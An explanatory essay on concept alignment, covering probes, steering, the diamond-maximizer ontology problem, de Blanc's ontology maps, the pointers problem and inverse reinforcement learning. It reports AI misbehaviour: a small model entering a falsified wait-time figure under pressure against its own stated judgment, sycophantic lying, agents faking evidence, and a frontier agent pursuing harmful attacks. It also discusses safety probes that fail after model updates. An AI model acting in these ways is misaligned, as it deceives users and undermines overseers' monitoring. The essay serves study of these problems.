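# Whose meaning should AI alignment target when models and people represent concepts differently?

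## How a model's concepts and human meanings can differ

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. These people state their intentions mostly in words. A developer writes a *specification*, the words, examples and tests that describe the intended behaviour, and a user types a request such as "write an honest summary". The model processes the request using *representations*, patterns of numbers inside it that stand for features of its input or of the world. A *concept*, for a person or a model, is a way of grouping cases in order to predict and decide. The model's representations may not group summaries the way the user does when calling them "honest".

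When the model and the person sort summaries differently, a summary can pass by one sorting and fail by the other. Someone then has to choose which sorting to use when judging whether the system did what the person asked. The proposed answers are easier to understand with some background on how language models work.

### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a *vector*, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts a token's vector in the light of the tokens before it, so the vector for "summary" comes out differently after "honest" than after "misleading". At the end the model compares the final vector with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write this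 last step as

P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x)ᵀ unemb(y)),

where x is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next token, emb(x) is the final vector and unemb(y) is the stored one. Multiplying the two gives each candidate a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

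Training sets these numbers without anyone assigning them meanings, so researchers have to find out afterwards what they stand for. An early clue came from word vectors, where subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". If this pattern holds across such pairs, adding one fixed vector to a male word gives roughly its female counterpart, and gender corresponds to a direction in the space. But the pattern is inconsistent. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, got 75% of such analogies right on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

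The standard tool for finding a concept inside a model is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's vectors while leaving the model unchanged. To build one for honesty, they would collect honest and dishonest summaries, run each through the model, and record the vector h at some layer. They would then look for weights w and a constant b such that the score w·h + b is positive for the honest summaries and negative for the dishonest ones. (*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the general form, Wh + b, which covers more than two classes.) The weights are a list of numbers as long as h, so they define a direction in the same space, and the score measures how far h lies along that direction.

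Researchers can also use the same direction to change the model's behaviour. In *steering*, they add a multiple of the direction to the model's vectors while it runs. When Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model mentioned the bridge more often.

A direction can stand for a concept because it detects the concept or because moving along it changes what the model does, and a direction that does one may not do the other. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found a direction that detected true statements across many subjects. Steering along it made the model's answers slightly worse, while directions specific to one subject steered well. Some concepts don't correspond to a single direction. For example, language models lay out the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues argue that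 a claim about a concept direction has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the layer, the definition of the feature and the data.

Researchers choose the label for a probe, and the label can be wrong. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones in four open models. They varied whether the correct answer in each training pair was also the one to which the model gave more probability. When it was, the probes did better on new questions than a baseline that scores answers by their average log-probability. When the correct answer was the less probable one, probes trained with the same labels did worse than the baseline. Other probes were trained only to tell which of two *wrong* answers the model gave more probability, and these still picked out correct answers on new questions. These results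 suggest that the probes had detected the model's tendency to give an answer. Likely answers and correct answers mostly coincide in a good model, so an ordinary test would not expose the mistake. A direction labeled "honest" could have the same flaw.

### How a shared word comes apart

People and models can use the same English words for different concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and both fit everything the linguist can observe. Quine's alternatives are harmless in practice because no behaviour ever distinguishes them, but the mismatches that matter for alignment do lead to different behaviour in some cases.

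Some differences are in *extension*, the set of cases a word or concept covers. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had attached the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. Such a classifier labels wolves in snow correctly but mislabels a dog in snow. Honesty is a subtler example. Ying and colleagues, working mainly with Llama 3.3 70B, found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as empirical facts, transferred well to others, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds. But the probes failed on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its earlier answer to match what the user says they believe. They scored about 0.55 there, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

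Someone who asks for an honest summary presumably doesn't want one slanted to flatter their opinions, but a detector that tracks only factual truth would not flag the slant. A probe trained on all the kinds of lying and truth together did well on all of them, so the information was in the model and the narrower probes had failed to pick it up. Their failure is therefore not good evidence that the model's concept is at fault.

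A model and a person can apply a concept to much the same cases but relate it differently to other concepts. Most people consider telling someone what they want to hear, when you think it false, a form of lying, close to the other forms. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In the 70B model, probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before post-training and 0.62 after it, and the probe directions had also moved apart. Such differences can affect how training generalises. A developer who penalises false statements in summaries may expect this to reduce flattery too, because the developer sees the two as close, but the model may not represent them that way.

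Adding a word to a prompt can also change a model's outputs in ways the word's ordinary meaning doesn't suggest. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) call the way a phrase changes a model's outputs its *operational semantics*. For example, asking Llama 3 8B for an "enthusiastic" article made the result more dishonest 97% of the time.

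Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found something similar with summaries. They had ten models, dating from 2023 to early 2025, summarise scientific texts, and counted conclusions that went beyond a study's own sample, for example by turning "patients in this trial improved" into a claim about patients in general. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one after a plain request, and 80 did when the prompt also told it to avoid inaccuracies. Across all models and prompts, the accuracy instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The experiment shows that a word's effect on a model can be very different from its meaning, though it doesn't explain why the instruction backfired, and the models are now old.

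Finally, a human word may have no counterpart among the model's concepts. Rane and colleagues describe a young child who watches the same amount of liquid go into a short glass and a tall one, and insists that the tall one holds more. The child has no concept of volume, so cannot yet represent what an adult means by fair shares of juice. Honesty may pose a similar problem because it relates what a writer says to what the writer believes, and researchers disagree about whether a language model has anything that plays the part of belief. A counterpart can also disappear, as when an agent built to make diamonds adopts a model of physics without carbon atoms.

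It is hard, however, to show that a model lacks a concept, because a probe can fail when the model represents the same information in another form. Linear probes for black and white stones were only 62–75% accurate on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. When Nanda and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues recount, probed for "my stone" and "your stone" instead, accuracy rose to 99%. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other. A failed search for "honest" might likewise mean only that the researcher probed for the wrong concept.

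### Predicting usage and acting on it

A model can have any of these mismatches and still represent accurately how people use words. Language models are first trained to predict human text, which is full of people calling things honest or dishonest, so a model needs good information about that usage to predict well. But that information may not determine how the model behaves, just as a competent fraudster knows what the victims would count as honest and deceives them anyway. Training on prediction corrects wrong predictions about the word "honest", but it has no comparable way of correcting dishonest conduct, which depends on what later training rewards.

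*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the gap between what a model judges to be right and what it does. It used 248 short scenarios, each with a fixed set of actions and some pressure to choose a wrong one. One version of each scenario describes a character from the outside and asks which action is right, and the other puts the model in the character's place. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's office and has to enter its average emergency wait, which was 38 minutes. The state pays a bonus for an average under 30, and Dana's job depends on the bonus. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model from the research institute Ai2, reliably answered that Dana should enter 38. When put in Dana's place, it entered 29 in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model took the action it had judged wrong in one in five. It did so less often in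 matched versions without the pressure.

The model reasoned in writing before giving its judgment but gave its action as a single letter with no reasoning, so some of the gap between them may come from that difference. When the model reasoned about the stakes first, its choices did move back towards its judgment. But the versions without pressure used the same two formats, so format alone can't explain why the gap was larger under pressure.

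The study detected no gap in several other models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B assistant and Ai2's Tulu 3 start from the same pretrained weights, but only Meta's acted against its own judgment. Because both began with the same pretrained grasp of right and wrong, the difference came from post-training.

These are small models choosing from lists of options. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a frontier model frequently went ahead with attacks that it said would harm real people when asked directly.

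### Standard, medium and arbiter

"Whose meaning should alignment target?" runs three questions together, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

The first concerns the *standard of correctness*, the meaning by which we judge whether the system did what the person asked. Peters and Chin-Yee chose faithfulness to the original text and did not check whether the original's conclusions were warranted. By their standard, a summary that repeats an exaggerated abstract word for word is fine. A reader who thinks an honest summary must not mislead would reject it, and measurement cannot settle which standard captures what "honest" means.

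The *medium* is the text, examples, or internal features (such as a steering direction) that carry the intended behaviour into the system. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model rewrites its own outputs to fit written principles and then trains on the rewrites. If one principle asks for honesty, the developers may have a human standard in mind, but what the model learns depends on how the word "honest" affects its rewrites. A developer could also use an odd phrase with no obvious link to honesty because it produces the best summaries, while still letting human readers judge the results.

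An *arbiter* decides the cases that a specification's wording inevitably leaves open, such as whether an honest two-sentence summary should mention that a drug worked only in one subgroup. Between people, such gaps rarely cause trouble. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, points out that a competent person fills in an underspecified request from context or else asks. With an AI system, the arbiter might be the user, the developer, a panel of editors or another model. Using another model is cheap and common, but a model that shares the system's skewed concept can't detect the skew. Jones and colleagues warn that an AI judge may accept a dishonest article as enthusiastic, in which case training on its verdicts would strengthen the link between enthusiasm and dishonesty that people object to.

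### Six answers

Proposals about whose meaning should count fall roughly into six groups. The first holds that the system should acquire the human concept of honesty, and that people's considered judgments about summaries determine whether it has. The second holds that honesty is a real pattern in the world that capable learners of any kind will tend to find, and that hard cases should be decided by that pattern rather than by people's judgments. The third, the public-meaning view, is that a summary must be honest in the sense competent speakers give the word, whatever the requester privately had in mind. A fourth, more practical group starts from the model's own reading and would phrase the instruction in whatever way gets the model to produce the intended summary. The fifth group, advocates of translation, would let people and models keep their own concepts and build a mapping between them,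 so that a person's "honest" picks out the right combination of features in the model. Finally, some researchers would have people learn the model's concepts and coin new words for distinctions that English doesn't yet make.

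## Why a goal can fail when the agent's model of the world changes

Under any of the six answers, the chosen meaning has to keep referring to the right things as the system learns. An agent's *ontology* is the full set of concepts it uses to model the world. Learning can change that set, and a goal written in the old concepts may then refer to nothing, or to the wrong thing. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding, in an agent's changing model of the world, the things its goal was meant to be about.

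Honesty is an awkward goal for studying this because people already disagree about what it covers. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) chose a goal whose meaning is much less open to dispute.

### The diamond maximizer

The task is to specify a program that would create about as much diamond as physics allows. The program may use unlimited computing power, since nobody has to build it. Diamond has an exact definition: a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and it counts as diamond while it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's *utility function*, the rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome, adds up the time that carbon atoms spend as diamond over the whole history of the universe. The agent picks the actions with the highest expected total.

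If the task stays hard even with a crisp goal and unlimited computing power, the complexity of human values can't be the only thing that makes alignment hard. (The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Yudkowsky's page, doubted that the diamond problem was much easier than the real one.)

The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* describes two gaps between the definition and a working agent. One is the *unknown substrate*, which means the programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but something unknown may underlie quarks. The other is the *unknown representation*, which means that even programmers who know exactly what diamond is may not know which numbers in the agent's model stand for it.

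### Searching for diamonds inside AIXI

The clearest example of the unknown representation is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are computer programs. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and predicts what the agent's sensors, such as a webcam, will record and how much reward the agent will receive. AIXI gives more weight to shorter programs, drops those whose predictions fail, and chooses the action with the highest weighted average of predicted reward across the remaining programs.

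To turn AIXI into a diamond maximizer, we would replace the predicted reward with the predicted amount of diamond. The reward is easy to find because every program has to print it, but the amount of diamond, if that number exists at all, is somewhere in the program's working memory in a format that nobody chose. One program might keep a list of atoms and their positions, while another stores the strength of a field at each point in space. Both could predict the webcam images perfectly, but a rule that counts diamonds in the list would give a meaningless result for the field. AIXI considers every program that fits the data, so no finite set of counting rules would work for all of them.

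The Arbital article gives an extreme example. A program might predict AIXI's webcam by simulating another universe, where a civilisation has evolved and is predicting the webcam for its own reasons. To count the diamonds around AIXI, the utility function would have to find that civilisation in the program's memory and decode its members' thoughts, and this would work only if they had already worked out the number.

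If the agent is rewarded for pictures of diamonds, which the programs do print, it can succeed by putting pictures in front of its webcam, without any real diamonds.

### Caring only about fundamental carbon

The programmers could avoid the problem of varied formats by imposing a single one. In the thought experiment, they know the atomic physics of about 1900 and nothing about nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, whose hypotheses are all simulated universes of classical atoms. Each atom is a record containing its element's number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the carbon records whose lists contain exactly four other carbon atoms. The thought experiment also assumes the agent has a rule for working out what its webcam would show in each simulated universe.

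Then the agent sees the results of nuclear and quantum experiments. We want it to conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, but none of its hypotheses contain nuclei. The simplest one that still fits is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer, also built from classical atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. On this hypothesis, the diamonds in our world are patterns in the computer's memory, and the utility function counts only diamonds in the universe outside the computer. AIXI-atomic will choose whatever actions it expects to increase the number of those diamonds, and it's hard to say what those actions would be.

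Adding hypotheses about quarks would not help if the utility function stayed the same. Suppose it returns 0 for every universe made of quarks, because it finds no 6s there. The expected utility of an action a is then

EU(a) = P(quarks) × 0 + P(atoms) × E[diamond | atoms, a].

The first term is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The second term decides what the agent does, even if the agent gives classical atoms a probability of one in a trillion. So an agent that is almost certain it lives in a quantum universe behaves exactly like one that rules this out. In effect, the agent cares only about diamonds whose carbon atoms are basic ingredients of the universe.

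The agent lacks *utility rebinding*, the ability to redefine the terms of its utility function when its model changes, so that they pick out in the new model what they were meant to pick out in the old one. People do this easily. A chemist who learns about nuclei already thinks of "carbon" as the stuff in diamonds and pencils, whatever that turns out to be, and revises the definition to match. The programmers of AIXI-atomic wrote down the definition but not the understanding behind it, so "count the 6s bonded to four other 6s" doesn't cover a model that has no 6s.

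A better definition only postpones the problem. Yudkowsky's definition of carbon by its six protons would still work after the agent discovered nuclei, but a later discovery could replace protons in the agent's model, just as nuclear physics replaced indivisible atoms. Some revisions also require a choice, such as whether carbon-14 counts. The agent could ask its programmers, but "programmer" is also a term in its old model, and the agent may need to work out what the term refers to in the new model before it can identify whom to ask.

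### De Blanc's map between models

An *ontological crisis*, as Peter de Blanc uses the term in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), occurs when an agent replaces its ontology and its utility function is not well defined on the new one. De Blanc proposed a candidate formula for rebinding in very small worlds, so the Arbital article slightly overstates the problem when it reports that nobody has one.

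De Blanc uses finite-state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the new state. Both the moves and the readings can be random. A matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a matrix A holds the probabilities of the sensor readings.

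The agent has a utility function U defined on the states of its old model, O₀, and needs one for its new model, O₁. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to an old state, or to a probability distribution over old states. The agent values a new state by translating it into the old model and applying U there, so its new utility function is U∘φ.

Nobody tells the agent which states correspond, so de Blanc relies on how they behave. He adds a second map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to stand in for the other. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict there what action x will do, and translate the result back. This should agree with the new model's own prediction:

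φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ.

The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings (A₀φ ≈ A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀). De Blanc measures each mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. A simple search adjusts φ and φ⁻¹ step by step to reduce the total divergence.

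In his example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four cells. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the other cells. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. The table below shows the best map from ten runs of the search. The last column is an added illustration for an agent that values the four old cells at 0, 1, 2 and 3.

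| New cell | Old cell under φ | Utility for de Blanc's goal | Utility for the graded goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | about 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent still heads for the right end, as most people would want, but the maps between the old and new models are less accurate in the middle of the corridor. In the new model, a step right from cell 2 leads to cell 3. To work out the same step through the old model, the agent translates new cell 2 to old cell 2, steps right to old cell 3, and translates back using the map φ⁻¹. This gives new cell 4 with probability 0.715 and new cell 3, the correct answer, with probability 0.283. The error does no harm here because the goal concerns only the ends of the corridor, which the maps match exactly.

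De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It requires both models to be written as matrices with the same actions and sensors, becomes intractable for large models, and can settle on a poor map.

Another difficulty, which more computing power would not remove, is that the method matches states only by how they behave and how they look to the agent's sensors. Suppose the old model distinguishes a vault holding a real diamond from one holding a perfect fake, but the two give the same readings and respond alike to every action. Swapping them in φ would not change de Blanc's score, though it would reverse which one the agent pursues.

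De Blanc's method also always returns a map, even when the goal refers to something that doesn't exist. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of an agent that has to find somebody's sister and learns that the person has no sister. We would want the agent to notice this, but de Blanc's method would give it the closest match instead.

Vassend's more recent *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) deals with a milder kind of change. It assumes that the agent's model is a graph of causes and effects, and defines the value of x given y as u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y), the value that x adds once y is in place. Vassend's principle is that once we hold a variable's direct effects fixed, nothing else in the graph except its own causes should alter the value it adds. If someone learns that orange juice and a medicine together produce a nasty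 side effect, they can add the side effect to the graph, revise the values next to it, and leave the rest unchanged. But both the juice and the medicine are still in the new graph. The principle is useful to an agent that knows which of its old variables have survived, and the diamond maximizer's main difficulty is working that out.

### Long before new physics

The Arbital article expects this problem to appear long before an AI overturns physics, when an agent finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows about. A real agent can't model an aeroplane atom by atom. It would use a model with several levels, representing wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would revise it whenever it found a more efficient one. Suppose it stops storing every carbon atom in a diamond and instead stores the type of crystal, its size and its flaws. The diamonds and the physics haven't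 changed, but a utility function that counts carbon atoms by looking for 6s in the model now returns zero.

Something like this happens in language models during ordinary training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares versions of Pythia, an open language model, saved at different points in training, including after 1 billion and 286 billion tokens. Early features that responded to particular tokens gave way to features for whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. These changes continued even after the model's accuracy had levelled off, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed them.

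The Arbital article suggests restricting an agent to models that people can read, such as models built from causes and effects. A separate program could then search the model for diamonds and repeat the search after every update. It might look for things that match a description ("bonds to four others of its kind"), or for whatever causes the pictures that people have labelled as diamonds. The first search can fail if the description doesn't hold in the new model, and the second can find the light that bounces off a diamond, which also causes the picture. So even when people can read an agent's learned model, it is still difficult to tie a goal to the right thing in it. Alignment researchers also discuss this difficulty as the pointers problem.

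Diamond may also be one of the easier cases. Pärnpuu argues that ontology identification is an umbrella term for several problems of very different difficulty. Sometimes the old category reduces to the new one, as carbon atoms reduce to nuclei with six protons. In other cases, many different arrangements can realise the same old category, or the two models divide things up so differently that their categories don't correspond. A goal can even fail when the model's level of detail stays the same, because the context has changed. For example, a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and a serious insult in another. Honesty similarly depends on context, and we have no definition of it as precise as the one for carbon.

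### From hand-coded goals to learned models

A language model learns its concepts and behaviour from data, rather than being given its goals through a written rule that counts records. People disagree about whether the diamond problem applies to such a system.

One commenter on the Arbital page thought the problem was an artefact of the example. The commenter argued that because diamond is so simple, people are inclined to describe the world by hand and specify where the diamonds are, which wouldn't have worked anyway. A realistic agent has to learn from experience what a programmer is, and on this view it can use the same learning to work out what a programmer is when its model of physics changes. Language models partly support this, since they are trained on both old and modern chemistry textbooks and use "diamond" sensibly when discussing either. The commenter still granted that there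 seemed to be a real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* argues that fairly simple training techniques could produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds, if we don't require it to make as many as possible. The agent would first learn a concept of diamond from ordinary data, and then developers would reward it for reaching diamonds. They would not need to locate the concept in the agent, because training would connect it to the agent's behaviour.

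I find the first half of this reply — that learning keeps concepts up to date — more convincing than the second.

As with honesty, an agent can make better predictions about diamonds without changing what it pursues. Rewarding it for reaching diamonds also reinforces an attraction to glitter or to being near diamonds. Once the agent has more options, it may satisfy these attractions without producing any diamonds.

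The original problem returns in full whenever developers attach something fixed to a model's internals. Many safety systems do this with probes, which check a model's vectors for signs of harmful requests or private information. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained such probes on two open models, froze them, and tested them again after routine updates. When the models were compressed by storing their numbers less precisely, about 2% of the probes lost 0.05 or more on the scale where guessing scores 0.5. After fine-tuning, 43% to 54% did, depending on the method. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusals least.

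The updated models usually still contained the information. New probes trained on them recovered most of the loss. Duan also realigned the updated model's vectors with the original's and reused the old probe, a repair that needs no labels and worked in all 111 cases that needed it. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same pattern in small models. Probe performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, and a map fitted to pairs of old and new vectors restored it in all nine cases.

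This repair has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, with the probe in place of the utility function. It works on far larger systems because researchers can run the same text through both versions of a model and see which vectors correspond, whereas de Blanc had to infer the correspondence from the models' structure. But it can't recover information the model has lost. When Dingeto trained models to bring their internal states closer to reconstructions of those states, newly trained probes failed too, so the information was gone.

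Some training changes a model's representations less than this. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked the directions for everyday concepts such as "breakfast" and "police" through 200 steps of reinforcement learning. At the layer with detailed results, the directions turned by roughly 11 to 15 degrees (cosine distances of 0.018 to 0.033). The run was short, but the result suggests that drift depends heavily on the kind and amount of training.

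A direction can also change its meaning while the model's weights stay fixed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers. They fitted it to keep working even when a prompt told the model to give the opposite of every true answer. They then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. By the end, the direction still sorted answers to basic science questions correctly, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The researchers suggest that the model may be taking on a role that the conversation cues.

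A single realignment would not easily repair this, because it would have to reverse some answers and leave others alone. Realignment also can't correct a probe that was wrong from the start. If a direction labelled "honest" really tracked likely answers, as the probes of Yu and colleagues seem to have done, the realigned direction will track them too. Detecting this error requires checking the probe's outputs against a standard that doesn't come from the model.

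## The case for aiming at human concepts

The person who made the request is the obvious source of such a standard. Someone who asks for an honest summary thinks of the world as containing authors, readers and their beliefs, and the request is about those things. On the human-concepts view, the summary succeeds if it is honest in that person's sense of the word. An AI system may use very different concepts to predict the world and to write, but its summary should still be judged by the person's concepts, because meeting a different standard would mean doing something the person didn't ask for.

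### Caring about what nobody sees

The main premise of this argument comes from *The Pointers Problem* (2020), an essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth. He imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks this world about as high as a similar one without the genocide. Pictures from a few other worlds include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news.

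The person cares about whether people are being killed, whatever the pictures show. But nobody observes the state of a whole country directly. It is a *latent variable*, a quantity that an agent infers from what it observes, and so is nearly everything else that people value. Our eyes register light, and we infer trees, cars and other people from it. Wentworth models a person as an agent that chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

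E[u(Z) | a],

where Z stands for the latent variables in the person's own model of the world. People can have such values without ever calculating u in full, since choosing between two actions only requires comparing the parts of the world that those actions affect. This is how someone can value the happiness of strangers they will never meet or think about.

The utility u depends on the actual values of Z. For example, someone who wants strangers to be happy wants them to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. But Z consists of variables in the person's model, which may not mean anything outside that model. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to these variables, and what "correspond" means here.

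Watching what people do won't show whether they care about the world or only about what they observe. Let o be what the person will observe after taking action a, and define v(o, a) = E[u(Z) | o, a], the utility they would expect the world to have once they had seen o. Averaging v over the possible observations gives E[u(Z) | a], so an agent that cares only about its observations, with utility v, makes the same choices as a person who cares about the world. An AI could learn v from someone's behaviour, predict them perfectly, and still have the wrong goal. If it controlled what the person sees, it could fake the evidence, like the agent rewarded for pictures of diamonds.

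The AI could ask people to rank its possible actions instead of pictures. People would then have to predict the consequences themselves, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world. Wentworth notes that genetic engineering would not have fit into a premodern thinker's model.

An AI can plan with the person's model and inherit its mistakes, or plan with a better model in which the things the person cares about may not be defined. The diamond maximizer faced a similar difficulty with utility rebinding, but it only had to carry a goal from its own old model to its new one. Here the goal is defined in another person's model, which the designers can't choose.

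None of this requires an AI to think in human concepts. It does make it hard to see how anything else could define success. If developers settled for faithfulness to the source text, for example, the person could still sensibly ask whether a faithful summary was honest. (Wentworth himself expects that some human concepts, such as "tree", match patterns that an alien or an AI would also recognise. If so, the choice between human concepts and categories in the world matters less for those concepts.)

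### Ghosts and depression

People sometimes value things that don't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. Persuading this person that the ghosts are happy would not satisfy the wish, and no one can make ghosts happy because there are none.

If the wish is a minor one, an AI can probably ignore it and attend to the person's other values. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, proposed a harder case in which nearly everyone in a community tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and this is why they are honest, work hard and don't murder their relatives. A member who learned that ghosts don't exist would eventually find something else to believe, and a good enough model of that person could predict what. But the person might not trust that future reaction today. They would want to think it over, perhaps with help, before anyone treated it as a guide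 to their real values.

Demski also separated several difficulties that Wentworth's essay discusses together. One is that people lack the processing power to evaluate a whole world by their own values. Another is that their behaviour is compatible with many sets of values. There is also the risk that, for an AI that aims to satisfy people's values, changing the values might be easier than changing the world. The difficulty most directly about concepts is that the AI's model may not contain the variables people care about.

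Depression is Demski's example of this. We talk about it as a hidden condition that causes a person's symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might model each symptom and each link between them without a variable for depression itself. If people then ask it to cure depression, it should not simply convince them that depression is gone, but it would also treat patients less effectively if it replaced its detailed model with their cruder one.

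Demski suggests considering the question from the perspective of the people asking for help. They need good reason to believe that the AI's estimates track how depressed patients really are. Agreement with people's own estimates would be a poor target because the AI could achieve it by fooling them. Similarly, a patient may trust a psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are over their own and still mean the same thing by "depressed". The human concept can therefore remain the standard even when no human is the best judge of whether it applies.

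### Inferring concepts and values together

To meet this standard, an AI has to find out what people's concepts are. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring what someone values from their actions. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that these methods can get a person's values badly wrong if they ignore how that person sees the situation.

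In the standard version, an observer watches a sequence of states and actions, ζ, and infers the reward function R that the person is pursuing:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R).

To calculate P(ζ | R), the observer usually assumes that the person plans with an accurate account of what each action leads to, written T. But people simplify. Rane and colleagues let the person plan with a simplified account T̃, which they call a *construal*, and have the observer infer both unknowns at once:

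P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃).

In one example, Alice wants a coffee and can get one from a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. In some neighbourhoods, she can reach the bakery only by cutting through an unlocked building, but she may not realise that any buildings are unlocked.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the two observers reach different conclusions. Alice makes three trips. On the first, ordinary streets lead to both the bakery and the restaurant, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose that on each trip she has a 0.9 probability of picking the place she prefers among those she thinks she can reach. Suppose also that the observer initially considers the four combinations below equally likely.

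| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings | Probability of her three trips | Probability after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 1% |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 9% |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 | 81% |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 9% |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the buildings considers only the top two rows and concludes with 90% confidence that she prefers the restaurant. An observer who considers all four rows gives the bakery 82%. Without Alice's first trip, even this second observer would give the bakery only about a one-in-three chance. Watching someone in situations where their view of the world doesn't affect what they can get helps separate what they want from how they see the world.

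Rane and colleagues ran the same comparison in three small mazes, with coloured squares as goals and blocks as buildings. Some blocks had notches that the simulated walker could pass through. When the walker used the notches, both methods inferred the right preference. When the walker overlooked them, it rarely reached its preferred goal, and the standard method inferred the wrong preference with high confidence. The joint method still inferred the right one.

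They also derived a limit on how much the standard assumption can cost. The difference in performance on the real task is at most

γ |R|max / (1 − γ)² × max‖T − T̃‖₁,

where |R|max is the largest reward, the last factor measures how far the person's account of the world departs from the true one, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on each future step relative to the one before. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the first factor from 90|R|max to 9,900|R|max, so a small misunderstanding can matter far more when the planner looks further ahead. This is a worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

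To see whether people reason like the joint method, the researchers showed 100 participants replays of four walkers going through the mazes. Participants judged whether each walker had realised that the notches were passable and whether the walker preferred the pink goal to the yellow one. In three of the cases, 98% or 99% identified the preference correctly. In the hard case, where the walker preferred pink but overlooked the notches, 70% did. Across the four cases, participants' preference judgments correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and at 0.757 with the standard method's.

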